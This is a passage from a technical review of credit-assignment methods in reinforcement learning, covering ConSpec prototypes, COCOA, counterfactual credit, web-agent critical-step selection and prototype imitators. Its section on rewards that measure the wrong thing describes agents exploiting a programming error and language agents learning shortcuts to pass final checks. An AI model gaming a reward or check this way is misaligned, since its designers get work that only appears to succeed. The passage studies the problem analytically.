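Key A occurs in every success under both policies. At first it is rare in failures and stands out clearly. Later it occurs in about 94% of failures, and the contrast has nearly vanished, although the task has not changed. If a and b are the probabilities of taking the two keys, the gap between successes and failures for key A is

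1 − P(A | failure) = (1 − a) / (1 − ab)

For key A, the gap is 0.91 under the early policy and 0.06 under the later one. For key B, it rises from 0.91 to 0.99, because nearly all remaining failures are now due to the lack of B. The comparison therefore identifies what the current policy still gets wrong, which overlaps with what the task requires but can differ from it a great deal. The formula also shows that the search for A is not fully separate from the search for B. Each key can be found on its own in the successes, but how often A appears in the failures depends on b.

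An ideal prototype for key A would have a best match of 1 when the agent takes the key and 0 when it doesn't, so its average score in the failures would equal P(A | failure). Under the later policy, this prototype could lower its loss from 0.94 to less than 0.01 by switching to key B. Sun and colleagues introduced freezing to prevent this drift, but the prototype has to be frozen in time. If the agent still takes key B in only 10% of episodes, the gap for key A falls below the required 0.6 once the agent takes A in about 43% of episodes.

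The problem is temporary if the agent also masters key B. When it takes each key 95% of the time, about half of the few remaining failures lack A, and the gap returns to 0.51. This recovery may be partly why ConSpec could learn these tasks without freezing.

### By-products, alternative routes and common causes

Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the agent takes the key. Under any policy, the lamp is then lit in exactly those episodes in which the agent has the key, so no number of ordinary episodes can separate the two. ConSpec could learn a prototype for the missing key, the lit lamp or a mixture of both. This makes no difference to training because the agent can light the lamp only by taking the key. But a person might conclude from the prototype that the door needs the light, and the exemplars would not correct the mistake because they show both. To test whether the door needs the light,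 someone would have to switch the lamp off and let the episode continue. Such cases are common because ConSpec compares observations and not actions, so a prototype for an action always matches something the action leaves visible.

If either of two keys opens a door, ConSpec may do better than counting each key separately. Its encoder can learn to represent both keys by similar vectors, as it does with boxes and tables, and a single prototype would then stand for "has a key". If the two routes look very different, say a key and an open window, a flexible network might still merge them, and the exemplars would show two unrelated scenes. If it doesn't merge them, a prototype for one route matches only the successes that took that route. When both routes are equally common, the prototype's average score in the successes is about 0.5, which is too low for its buffers to freeze.

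A lopsided split is more misleading. If 70% of the successes use key A and no failure does, the prototype for key A passes the threshold. ConSpec's intrinsic reward then encourages the agent to take key A, so successes with only key B become rarer. Eventually every new success includes key A, and the task appears to require it. Key B would still open the door, but ConSpec has trained the agent not to rely on it alone.

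Comparing successes with failures can't identify a necessary step that the agent takes in *every* episode. If a room is dark and every policy so far has switched on a torch at the start, that step appears in all successes and all failures, so the gap is zero and ConSpec would leave it out. A step's absence from the prototypes is therefore no evidence that the agent could skip it.

Sometimes a third factor causes both the step and the success. Suppose the agent starts close to the key in half of the episodes and far away in the other half. When it starts close, it succeeds in 90% of episodes and, with time to spare, also passes a plant in 90%. When it starts far away, both figures are 10%. For a given starting position, passing the plant makes success neither more nor less likely. Yet the plant appears in 82% of successes and only 18% of failures. That gap of 0.64 is enough for the buffers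 to freeze with a prototype for the irrelevant plant, after which later failures can't correct it.

A prototype could separate the episodes even better, with a gap of 0.8, by matching the first observation, which shows how close the key is. The match would correctly indicate an easy episode, but it would reflect luck rather than anything the agent did.

### A decisive act that nobody observes

In the cases so far, the critical step leaves a trace in the recorded observations, but it may not in the task studied in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025). Two agents in a grid world each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one when both doors are open. Whoever uses the key first must therefore drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine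 cells around it, and a dropped key looks the same as an untouched one. Malenfant and Richards call the drop a necessary critical step and, because the other agent can't observe it, a "hidden gift".

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, not including ConSpec. All nine ended up obtaining the collective reward less often than agents that acted at random, and several stopped dropping the key altogether. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Malenfant and Richards then added each agent's own last action to its observations, so that it could remember having dropped the key. With this information, agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method did much better than random, though their success rate swung widely. Three algorithms that were more elaborate still failed.

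If success means that both doors are open, ConSpec's prototypes for the agent that receives the key would probably match finding the key and opening its door. These steps are necessary, but the prototypes can't show that the key was available only because the other agent had left it, since that event left no trace in the encoder's input. Prototypes for the agent that gives the key away are more likely to capture the drop, provided that its observations include its own last action. Even then, the drop doesn't occur in all of its successes, because in some of them the other agent used its key first. The drop also occurs in failures where the other agent didn't use the key it was given, just as the agent picked up key A in failures where it missed key B.

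### Would the reward have come anyway?

The plant in the earlier example is associated with success but contributes nothing to it. A method called Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA) aims to measure contribution directly. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, published in 2023, define the contribution of an action a in state s to a rewarding outcome u as

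w(s, a, u) = P(u follows | s, a) / P(u follows | s) − 1 = P(a | s, u follows) / π(a | s) − 1

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks the action, and "u follows" covers any later time step (strictly, the formula sums the probabilities over these steps). The middle expression compares the chance of the reward after this action with the chance under the policy's usual mix of actions. If they are equal, w is 0 and the choice made no difference. The expression on the right equals the middle one by Bayes' rule. It compares how often the agent chose the action when the reward followed with how often it chooses that action in general, so a neural network can learn it from recorded episodes.

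In the task with keys A and B, suppose the agent stands next to key A. Taking it has w = 1/a − 1, which is 9 for the early policy and 0.05 for the later one. Like ConSpec's contrast, this number shrinks as the agent learns the step, though it doesn't depend on how often the agent takes key B. But COCOA also evaluates the action the agent did not take. Leaving the key has w = −1 under both policies, because the reward never follows. COCOA therefore still shows that the task requires key A, however well the agent has learned to take it.

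The plant also no longer seems important, because COCOA compares different actions from the same state. Given the starting position, turning towards the plant doesn't affect the reward, so its contribution is 0. This works only if the state includes whatever influences both the action and the reward. If the agent can't see how far away the key is, that common cause is hidden, and the method may again count an association as a contribution.

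The choice of outcome also matters. An earlier method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, measured how much an action contributed to reaching a later *state*. Meulemans and colleagues show that this method credits almost every earlier action, because a detailed state contains information about most of them. In their one-dimensional key-to-door task, the state records whether the agent has the key, so the earlier method credits taking the key even for the apples collected along the way. COCOA learns that taking the key has no effect on the apples. With 100 steps between key and door and exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while the earlier method did barely better than a basic algorithm that credits every action with the whole return.

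ConSpec assigns a single label to the whole episode, so it can't separate rewards in this way. If success means a high total score, an episode without the key can be labeled a success because the agent happened to collect many apples.

People sometimes want to know how an agent got a reward, even if the reward would have come anyway. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) defines the cause of an event as something without which the event would not have happened. It takes this definition from a tradition that goes back to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, and applies it to single decisions. Suppose either of two keys opens a door, and the agent takes key A but would certainly have taken key B otherwise. By this definition, taking key A did not cause the success, and COCOA's coefficient is 0. But the agent did open the door with key A, so a prototype for key A would correctly describe how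 it got through, even though, as the coefficient correctly indicates, it didn't need that key.

COCOA also averages over chance events. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the problem with a task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. The agent's last action decides whether it gets the reward on the "skill" branch, while a coin toss decides on the "luck" branch. Under a random policy, both branches give the reward half of the time, so COCOA's coefficient for the first action is 0 on either branch. Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves more credit on the skill branch, where the agent could have secured the reward. None of the earlier methods they examined gave fully correct credit in this task.

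Their own method keeps the chance events of the recorded episode wherever state and action stay the same, replaces some of the actions with those of a *baseline policy*, and simulates the rest. It repeats this with different sets of actions and divides the change in return among the actions. In a successful 13-step run through a small world with a key and a door, the result depended heavily on the baseline. When the baseline acted randomly, nearly all steps received similar credit, because a random agent would probably get any of them wrong. When the baseline walked straight to the goal and ignored walls, the moves after the door received almost no credit, because that policy would have made them anyway. Taking the key and opening the door received similar credit in both cases.

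How much a step matters therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. ConSpec has no explicit baseline, but its stored failures serve as one, so key A looks critical compared with a beginner's failures and trivial compared with those of an agent that has mastered it. The baseline affects how much successes and failures differ at a step, but not whether the step is strictly necessary.

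COCOA and the method of Li and colleagues have a causal interpretation, but they assign numbers to actions in particular states and don't group the states into situations such as "has picked up a flat object". COCOA also has to learn how likely each action was given the reward, and this probability changes with the policy. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) avoids a learned model by counting how often events occur. It classifies each time step as a causal "bookmark" or not, which is closer to identifying critical steps. The counts give an exact test, but only when there are few enough states to list in a table.

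*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution. If a model predicts how the episode would have continued after a different action, the estimate also depends on the model and on which alternative action was chosen. Running the changed episode in the environment removes only the dependence on the model.

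### Patterns that successful episodes share

Another line of theory studies what successful episodes have in common, without considering causes. In *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026), Dane Malenfant, a co-author of the ConSpec paper, defines an *invariant core*. He describes each episode as a series of abstract events. A pattern's *coverage* is the share of successful episodes that contain it. The core consists of the largest patterns with high coverage, or with 100% coverage in the exact version.

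The definition of the exact core doesn't use failures, so the core always includes the start and the goal if every episode begins and ends in the same place. If there are two routes that share only those two points, the core contains nothing else. ConSpec's failure term would at least exclude the start.

Malenfant proves that the exact core is fragile. If every success uses the upper route and a lower route then becomes possible with some tiny probability, every step specific to the upper route drops out of the core. This is correct if the core is a list of what the task requires, since one exception shows that a step isn't necessary. But the list is then useless for describing what successful agents usually do.

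Allowing some exceptions solves this problem. Let p₀ be the probability of success and ε the largest change in the probability of any set of episodes when behaviour or environment shifts. As long as ε is smaller than the probability of a success that contains the pattern, the new coverage satisfies

new coverage ≥ old coverage − ε / p₀

A shift of 0.2 percentage points lowers coverage by at most 0.4 points when half of all episodes succeed, but it can lower coverage from 100% to 80% when only 1% succeed, as with the early policy for keys A and B. So what successes have in common is least stable when successes are rare, which is when ConSpec starts to learn its prototypes.

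The bound matters most when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment changes whenever the others update their policies. Malenfant shows that a pattern with more coverage than it needs survives a minimum number of updates, which is inversely proportional to the size of the updates. However, coverage does not measure whether an agent can still carry out the pattern, because all successes may contain it even as the chance of success falls towards zero.

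He also tested whether falling coverage gives early warning of failure. He scored each signal by average precision, which is 1 if the signal ranks every coming failure above every non-failure. In a task where two agents choose a route to shared food, falling coverage scored 0.971 and the trend in reward scored 0.743. But he chose this signal after the one fixed in advance had scored only 0.526, so the result is exploratory. Two other studies followed plans fixed in advance, and coverage beat the comparison signals by 0.592 to 0.355 in a control task and by 0.384 to 0.345 in image classification. Coverage in those two studies was the share of starting points or images that the system handled reliably, so they don't test patterns of several steps. The results support monitoring coverage, but they aren't evidence that shared patterns cause success.

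### When the reward measures the wrong thing

All of these methods take the definition of success as given, and for ConSpec it usually depends on the measured reward, even if the designer intended something else. Suppose a programming error lets the agent slip through a gap beside the locked door, and the program counts this as leaving by the door. Once most of the stored successes use the gap, ConSpec can learn a prototype for approaching it, just as it could have learned one for taking the key, and give the agent intrinsic reward for this step of the exploit.

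Language models that carry out long tasks have a similar problem. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* describes agents that learn shortcuts to satisfy the final check. It criticises existing rewards for intermediate steps as mostly based on correlation, and proposes estimating what each step contributes to a verified success.

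Better causal estimates can remove steps that only look useful, but they can't remove an exploit that does produce the measured reward. COCOA would correctly rate slipping through the gap highly, because the agent would have got no reward without it. The exemplars may help, since a person who watches the agent pass beside the door can see that something is wrong, but only if they know what the designer intended. Neither the reward nor the prototype contains this information.

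## Training experiments: do the prototypes find critical steps and help the agent?

Theory can show when comparing successes with failures reveals a critical step, but only experiments can show whether ConSpec finds such steps in practice. Sun and colleagues, who presented ConSpec at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, tested it on five groups of tasks. Their learning curves show how much it helps an agent learn, but we can only tell whether the prototypes stand for critical steps by looking at what they match.

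### The tasks and the rival methods

| Tasks | Steps per episode | Runs | Prototypes | Rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrangeTree | 65 | 10 | 8 | PPO, Synthetic Returns, CURL |
| One, two, three or four keys | 105, 205, 305 or 405 | 10 | 8 | Synthetic Returns, TVT, RUDDER, RND |
| Delayed Pong, Bowling and AirRaid | 600 | 5 | 3 | PPO |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,200 | 10 (4 more excluded) | up to 20 | PPO, RIMs, Decision Transformer |
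| Delayed Hopper, Walker and Half Cheetah | 250 | 5 | 3 at first | PPO |

A run is one complete training from its own random starting point. The paper presents most results as curves of the median and quartiles across runs and gives few numbers, so the effect sizes are approximate.

The rival methods work as follows:

- **PPO** is the backbone without ConSpec, so it shows what ConSpec adds.
- **Synthetic Returns** (by Raposo and colleagues), **RUDDER** and **Temporal Value Transport, or TVT** (by Hung and colleagues), are the methods from the background section that connect a late reward directly to a distant step.
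- **Random Network Distillation (RND)** rewards novelty. One network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, and the agent earns extra reward for observations on which it does so badly, because these are usually new.
- **CURL** trains the image encoder to give similar vectors to two random crops of the same picture, without regard to reward.
- **Decision Transformer** learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given what has happened so far and the return still to be achieved.
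- **Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs)** divide an agent's memory into modules that exchange little information.

Sun and colleagues made some effort to be fair to these methods. The published version of Synthetic Returns solved neither OrangeTree nor the tasks with several keys, so they improved its results by changing its last layer and used the new version throughout. However, they chose ConSpec's settings by searching for the highest reward, while RND, RIMs and the Decision Transformer for Atari ran largely with default settings. Some of the other methods might have done better with the same amount of tuning.

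### OrangeTree and the keys

In OrangeTree, the agent has 15 steps to pick up an object, waits for 40 steps and then has 10 steps to get an orange worth 10 points. With ConSpec, agents came close to the maximum reward. PPO did not solve the task, either alone or with Synthetic Returns or CURL added.

Synthetic Returns can handle long delays, but Sun and colleagues attribute its failure here to the variety of flat objects, which means that no single state marks the critical step. They suggest that CURL learns to ignore changes to the image but not differences that are irrelevant to success. Both explanations are plausible. Running Synthetic Returns with only one flat object, always in one colour, would test the first directly.

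All four rival methods learned to fetch a single key in the key-to-door tasks, but their performance collapsed as the number of keys grew. ConSpec learned all four versions of the task quickly. RND is good at exploration and still failed with more keys, so exploration alone evidently wasn't enough. The pattern was the same in another set of tasks, where the agent could take each key without having taken the earlier ones. ConSpec also worked with a different backbone, Hung and colleagues' memory-based agent.

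Sun and colleagues found that ConSpec's training time, excluding exploration, stayed roughly constant as the number of keys rose from one to four. This fits their argument that a learner can find each critical step separately once it has successes to look back on. Total training time still grows, because each additional key makes a first success less likely.

In a side experiment, the Decision Transformer could not solve even the task with one key unless Sun and colleagues restricted the actions the agent could take. The reason may be that it learns to imitate actions, including the many random moves in an untrained agent's episodes, whereas ConSpec only needs to recognise the state in which the key is gone.

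### Games and simulated bodies

In the three delayed Atari games, the agent receives its whole score at the end of the episode. PPO alone did not solve them, and adding ConSpec improved performance in each. In the ordinary versions, where the agent receives points as it earns them, PPO did about equally well with and without ConSpec. ConSpec therefore seems to help by dealing with the delay, as intended.

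Rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, and PPO alone usually scores zero. It made progress when combined with ConSpec and a simple rule that makes the agent act at random now and then. Two successful episodes were enough for it to start learning how to obtain the first reward. RIMs and the Decision Transformer scored zero, even though Sun and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer up to 36 chance successes. Both methods did learn another Atari game, Breakout, so faulty implementations probably don't explain the zero scores.

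The result for Montezuma's Revenge rests on 10 runs, and Sun and colleagues excluded four others that the software had terminated during training. Excluding them does little harm if the crashes were unrelated to the agent's performance, but numerical errors often accompany unstable learning, so the excluded runs may have been worse than average. If all four had ended at zero, the median of all 14 runs would lie between the seventh and eighth best, which is about the lower quartile of the 10 reported runs. The typical agent would then look less successful, although the best runs would still show that ConSpec can make progress in this game.

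The remaining tasks involve simulated bodies that hop, walk or run. Normally the agent receives reward for every bit of forward movement. In the delayed versions, it receives the accumulated reward only when it passes the next distance mark. ConSpec improved performance for all three bodies, although running has no obvious equivalent of a key. Sun and colleagues cite research suggesting that continuous movement consists of "atomic moves", but they also counted episodes here as successful if they were among the highest-scoring. A prototype may then match a posture that is typical of fast running, such as a long stride, even if that posture isn't necessary. Faster learning therefore doesn't prove that a task has critical steps or that the prototypes have found them.

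### Judging a prototype by the frames that match it

To find out what the prototypes stood for in OrangeTree, Sun and colleagues collected successful episodes and looked at the observations with the highest match scores. For one prototype, these consistently showed the agent picking up a flat object, either a box or a table, of any colour. In the key-to-door tasks, different prototypes matched different keys. The paper shows such frames only for OrangeTree and the grid worlds, so what the prototypes matched in the games and the movement tasks is unknown.

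This procedure shows where in an episode each prototype's score peaks. If one prototype peaks at the first key in every episode and another at the second, the two distinguish the keys, which is good evidence that ConSpec can separate several critical steps without anyone labelling them.

Inspecting the frames gives weaker evidence of *why* the score peaks there. In the grid worlds, the best-matching frames show the agent already outside the room, with the coloured key gone. The prototype therefore matches the result of taking the key, but the agent's position might also contribute to the score. Episodes in which the agent left the room without the key would separate the effect of the missing key from that of the agent's position, but these episodes are failures, so a gallery of successes omits them.

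The same problem affects OrangeTree. Every success there involves a flat object, so the frames would look the same even if the prototype matched picking up *any* object. ConSpec's loss discourages such a prototype, since the agent picks up a ball or a jack in many failures, but only the match scores in those failures could confirm that the loss had this effect. The best frame alone also doesn't show whether other frames in the episode scored almost as high.

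A numerical test would be easy. The game engine tracks which object the agent is holding at every step, so one could label all frames automatically, including those from failures, and measure how well the match score separates frames where the agent is holding a flat object from the rest. Sun and colleagues don't report such a measurement. They also discuss only one of the eight OrangeTree prototypes, so the other seven may have matched the same step, a different one, or something irrelevant that successes have in common.

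### Black tables and pink walls

Besides inspecting the prototypes, Sun and colleagues changed the environment after training. The agent had trained with objects in six colours, none of them black. When they introduced black boxes and tables, the flat-object prototype matched these immediately, and the agent solved the task without further training. The prototype had therefore not merely memorised the six colours. The test does not show that the prototype responds to flatness, however, because boxes and tables also differ from balls and jacks in other ways, such as having straight edges. Testing a flat disc or a box with a pointed top would help to separate these features.

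The paper attributes the agent's success with black objects to the prototype, but the prototype cannot have helped directly during the test, because a trained policy picks its actions without consulting ConSpec's network. The policy network itself must have learned to treat black objects like those in other colours. ConSpec's reward for flat objects of every colour may have encouraged this during training, but the variety of colours may have done so too.

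In another test, Sun and colleagues moved the task from a room with grey walls and a blue floor to one with pink walls and a green floor. The prototype again matched flat objects immediately, but the policy did not succeed at first. They then trained the policy in the new room for up to 20 gradient steps, keeping ConSpec's network unchanged, and the policy came close to the maximum reward.

Before this retraining, the prototype still correctly indicated what success required in the new green-floored room, because reaching the orange still required a flat object. But it was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Someone who saw the prototype respond to the room with a table in it could easily have concluded that the agent would pick up the table and reach the orange, and would usually have been wrong.

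The test doesn't show what went wrong in the policy. The agent may have stopped responding to flat objects, or it may still have picked them up but failed to find its way to the tree. Either would lower the success rate. Recording which object the agent picked up in the new room before retraining would distinguish these cases. If it chose the flat object well above half of the time, it would have kept its preference for flat objects and lost some other skill.

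The quick recovery is evidence that a prototype can help an agent learn. In the new room, the agent received intrinsic reward as soon as it picked up a flat object, instead of waiting about 50 steps for an orange. But the policy also started with much of what it had learned in the old room. The paper doesn't describe retraining the same policy without the intrinsic reward, so it is unclear how much the prototype contributed to the recovery.

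### What happens when parts of ConSpec are removed

Sun and colleagues also gave ConSpec only three prototypes for the task with four keys, fewer than the number of critical steps. The agent could still solve the task, even though its prototypes left out at least one key. We therefore can't tell from an agent's final success whether its list of prototypes is complete.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because in this task the agent needs the earlier keys to take a later one. Suppose the three prototypes match the second, third and fourth keys but miss the first. The intrinsic reward for the second key comes about 100 steps after the first key, and discounting with γ = 0.99 leaves 37% of it. The reward at the final door comes almost 400 steps after the first key, so only about 2% of it is left. A few well-placed prototypes thus shorten the delay between a step they miss and the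 next reward. In a task where the agent can take the keys in any order, a missing prototype might matter more.

In the task with one key, 40 prototypes worked as well as eight. That task has only two critical steps, so at least 38 of the 40 must have been duplicates or matched something else. Performance also depended little on the number of prototypes in the task with four keys. The designer therefore does not need to know the number of critical steps before training. This is a drawback for explanation, however, because the number of prototypes reflects the designer's choice, and equally good agents for the same task can have three or 40. Zhu and colleagues' objection to repetitive prototypes in image networks applies here as well.

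The paper also doesn't compare the prototypes across its 10 runs. Finding the same keys in every run would strengthen the case that the prototypes reflect the task. If the runs found different subsets and all agents still succeeded, each list would be one of several possible explanations.

ConSpec learned the tasks with several keys as well without freezing as with it, but that experiment measured reward, not whether each prototype kept its meaning. A prototype could have moved from the first key to the third while the policy continued to take both. Someone who wants to use the exemplars as an explanation therefore still has a reason to freeze them, even when the learning curves are identical.

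The agent did fail to solve the task with four keys when Sun and colleagues blocked the gradients to the prototypes. ConSpec's benefit therefore does not come simply from extra reward for resemblance to arbitrary vectors. The paper gives little detail about this experiment. It would be useful to know whether the encoder continued to train, because an encoder could in principle learn to map critical steps onto fixed random vectors.

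Changing the weight of the intrinsic reward from 0.2 to 0.5 made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge, OrangeTree and the task with four keys, with five runs for each setting. The results don't depend on finely tuning this weight, although the two values cover only a narrow range.

### No independent replication

As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of these experiments and no later study that compares ConSpec directly with newer methods. The evidence that its prototypes find critical steps therefore comes from a single paper by its developers. They published their code, and the grid-world experiments are small enough that repeating them should take little compute. Researchers also still use similar tasks. *Look Back* (2026), for instance, tests another approach to credit assignment on a version with a key, random distracting rewards, a door and a treasure,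 in that order.

### Paired runs of a web agent

The idea of comparing successes with failures has also spread to agents based on language models. These agents carry out long tasks, such as booking a trip on a website, and often learn only at the end whether they succeeded. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and compares their outcomes. Basic GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a mistake in a successful attempt receives as much credit as the decision that made the attempt succeed.

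Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, used paired attempts to find the decisions that matter. They worked with two versions of the Qwen3-VL model, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and first trained them to imitate successful runs of a stronger model, GPT-5.1. This gave them more than 150,000 examples of single steps. Most situations were then routine for the imitating models, so Liu and colleagues searched for a smaller set on which to continue with reinforcement learning:

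1. They paired a verified success with a failed run of the same task. As a secondary source, they paired the shortest success with longer ones to find detours.
2. A language model assigned the failure to one of eleven categories, such as leaving out a final booking or login step.
3. Working backwards from the end, a program looked for two steps, one from each run, at which the browser was in a similar state but the agents acted differently. It compared the web addresses, the visible page elements, the agents' notes and how far each run had progressed.
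4. The program scored each candidate pair. Similarity of the states counted for half of the score, the contrast between the actions for a quarter, and signs of the assigned type of failure for the remaining quarter.
5. From the best pair that passed several quality checks, they kept only the situation and the action of the successful run.

Liu and colleagues describe the result as the last point where the two runs match and then diverge, though the highest-scoring pair isn't necessarily the last. In one example, both runs had reached the login panel of a job site. The successful agent clicked the sign-in button, and the other scrolled away. The search produced about 4,500 such examples, roughly 3% of the number of steps used for imitation.

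The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on three collections of web tasks:

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, imitation only | 82.7 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| plus reinforcement learning on all steps | 84.4 | 60.8 | 53.0 |
| plus reinforcement learning on critical steps | 86.4 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| 32 billion parameters, imitation only | 86.5 | 66.1 | 51.6 |
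| plus reinforcement learning on critical steps | 87.6 | 68.1 | 59.3 |

Training on the selected steps improved both models on all three collections, by 1.2 to 7.7 percentage points. For the smaller model, it also beat training on all steps by 2.0 to 5.7 points, and training on all steps did worse than imitation alone on WebTailBench. The improvement therefore depended on selecting the steps, not just on the additional training.

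It is less certain that the *contrast* was responsible, because the selected examples were also balanced across types of failure and websites, and were harder than average. A more informative control would have been a set of equally difficult steps chosen without comparing runs. Each percentage is an average over three evaluations of a single trained model, so the percentages do not show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

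ConSpec tries to find one kind of situation across many episodes and represents it as a vector, while RMSWeb finds single decisions and leaves them as separate examples. People can read an RMSWeb pair directly, since it shows two agents on nearly the same page and what each did next. Matching the states also removes some differences between successes and failures that are unrelated to the decision, such as an easier starting point. But 4,500 pairs are too many for anyone to read, and RMSWeb does not group them into a short list of critical steps.

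The pairs are also only presumed to be critical. Liu and colleagues did not return the failed agent to the login panel and make it click the button. Even after clicking it, the agent might have failed for another reason, or the earlier part of the run might already have made success impossible. *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls for this kind of check, or well-justified assumptions, before anyone makes a strong causal claim about a step.

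Liu and colleagues did measure whether the selected decisions were difficult for the model they were training. Before reinforcement learning, the model on average gave the action from the failed run a higher probability than the correct one. Training raised the correct action's probability above the wrong action's, which changed little. The selected steps were therefore steps where the policy was weak, but not necessarily steps that every successful run needs.

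Other methods also combine these kinds of information. *RELACE* (2026) compares different actions taken from matching states, and *Self-Credit* (2026) uses both successful and failed runs to assign credit to individual steps.

### Successful runs contain mistakes, and failed ones good decisions

An episode's label, success or failure, can be a poor guide to whether its individual steps were right. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, had a language model look for mistakes in 1,400 runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model classified 29.8% of the steps in successful runs as wrong and 42.4% of those in failed runs as right. These figures depend on the model's judgement, but *TrajEvolve* (2026) also found unnecessary steps in a successful run by repeating it with steps removed. Four of the ten steps in that run, a household task, were unnecessary, and all four were spent searching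 the wrong drawers.

Wasted steps in successful episodes are a minor problem for ConSpec as long as they vary between episodes, because a prototype must match something in every success. Good decisions in failed episodes are a bigger problem because they can drive a prototype away from a necessary step, as with key A once the agent had mastered it.

To address this, SCOPE looks for mistakes in each run separately. The agent's own model reviews its successes and failures, using successful runs of the same task as hints when it reviews a failure, and writes a short correction for each mistake. Training then applies each correction only at the steps it concerns. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SCOPE completed 97.7% of household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark and 85.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 75.0% and 63.3% for GRPO.

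Only a small part of this gain can be traced to picking out individual steps. In a separate comparison on ALFWorld, the full method reached 98.4%, and a version that applied one general correction to all steps of a run reached 96.1%, a difference of three of the 128 test episodes. Leaving out a reward for short successful runs had a larger effect, lowering the result to 93.0%. There is therefore much stronger evidence that SCOPE trains good agents than that its choice of critical steps is the reason.

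Early in training, there may also be no success to compare the failures with. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that in the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups of attempts on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. They instead ask a general-purpose model whether each step made progress towards the goal. Adding this to GRPO raised a small agent's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. The model can find useful steps in a group that contains no success, but its answers rely on prior knowledge of kitchens and shops, which ConSpec doesn't have, as it can only learn from outcomes.

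### Steps that are critical for one policy

In these tasks, nobody knows the correct list of critical steps. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which the right answer can be computed. A language model controls an agent in a corridor of 10 cells, with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The method compares the policy with an improved version of itself, instead of comparing successes with failures. After an episode, a second language model reads what happened and writes advice for each earlier state. The policy then faces the same state again with the advice in its prompt, and the change in its action probabilities serves as an estimate of credit:

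A(s, a) = β · log[ π′(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ] + a constant for the state

Here π₀ is the original policy, π′ is the policy with the advice, and β is a scaling factor. The *advantage* A measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state.

The paper proves that for any two policies, this relation holds for *some* reward function. That alone does not make the estimate correct, because that function may not be the task's. Bad advice would also change the probabilities, and some reward function would fit that change too. The corridor gives better evidence because the true advantages can be calculated there. About 10 episodes per estimate gave a small error, while averaging the returns took about 1,000 episodes to do as well.

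The paper then scores how critical each state is by how much the policy would have to change there to improve. The true scores peak at the key, which the agent must pick up, and at a state on the way there, where the original policy often fails to keep moving towards the key. The method found both peaks. A language model that read 1,000 episodes and named the critical state in each found only the key.

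ConSpec's prototypes would probably also mark the key and not the other state, since having the key most clearly separates successes from failures. That would be correct about the task but would miss where this policy goes wrong. If the policy already walked reliably to the key, the peak on the way there would disappear, even though the corridor, the key and the door would be unchanged.

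## Imitation and wrapper studies: do prototypes reproduce a policy's choices?

ConSpec's success prototypes may have little to do with how a particular policy picks its actions. Researchers have studied the policy itself by fitting action prototypes to what it does, whether or not it succeeds.

These prototypes can be learned from an agent that never succeeds, because it still picks an action at every step. But the training doesn't single out the steps that matter. In the key-to-door task, a prototype for "move up" might cover walking up to the key, walking up to the door and drifting upwards in the waiting room. Taking the key gets its own prototype only if that helps predict the agent's next action.

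The two main designs are imitators and wrappers. An *imitator*, such as ProtoX, learns from recordings to predict what the agent will do. A *wrapper*, such as PW-Net, keeps most of the agent's network, replaces the last part with a comparison to prototypes, and then acts in the agent's place.

### How ProtoX learns its prototypes

Ragodos and colleagues trained ProtoX on 30,000 pairs of a state and the action a trained agent chose in it. Each state is the last few frames of a video game. This training, called *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary classification with the agent's action as the correct answer. It requires neither the game nor the agent's network.

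An example helps a person only if it resembles the case it is meant to explain. ProtoX therefore starts by training an encoder to represent visual similarity, using sets of four states: a starting state, one close to it in time with the same action, one close to it in time with a different action, and one from a distant part of the episode. The encoder learns to place the starting state nearer to the one with the same action than to the one with a different action, and to keep the last two states well apart. Its weights stay fixed after this pre-training.

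Visual similarity alone would separate situations that require the same action. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, Mario jumps over both holes and green pipes, which look nothing alike. ProtoX therefore adds a linear layer A that can move such states closer together. To stop this layer from undoing the pre-training, the loss includes the penalty ‖AᵀA − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. This penalty is zero if A preserves all distances, as a rotation does, so it keeps the layer nearly *isometric*. In one example, the states nearest to a jump over a hole were all similar-looking jumps before this layer was applied, but included jumps over a pipe afterward.

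ProtoX starts with the same number of prototypes for every action. It converts the distance d between the encoded state and a prototype into a similarity, exp(−0.05 × d), which is 1 at distance zero and halves about every 14 units. The *evidence* for an action is a weighted sum of the similarities to all prototypes, including those of other actions. ProtoX predicts the action with the most evidence.

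Suppose Mario is standing in front of a pipe and there are only three prototypes, with these invented distances and weights:

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for "jump" | Weight for "run" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping over a pipe | 4 | 0.819 | 10 | −3 |
| Jumping over a hole | 20 | 0.368 | 8 | −2 |
| Running on clear ground | 30 | 0.223 | −4 | 12 |

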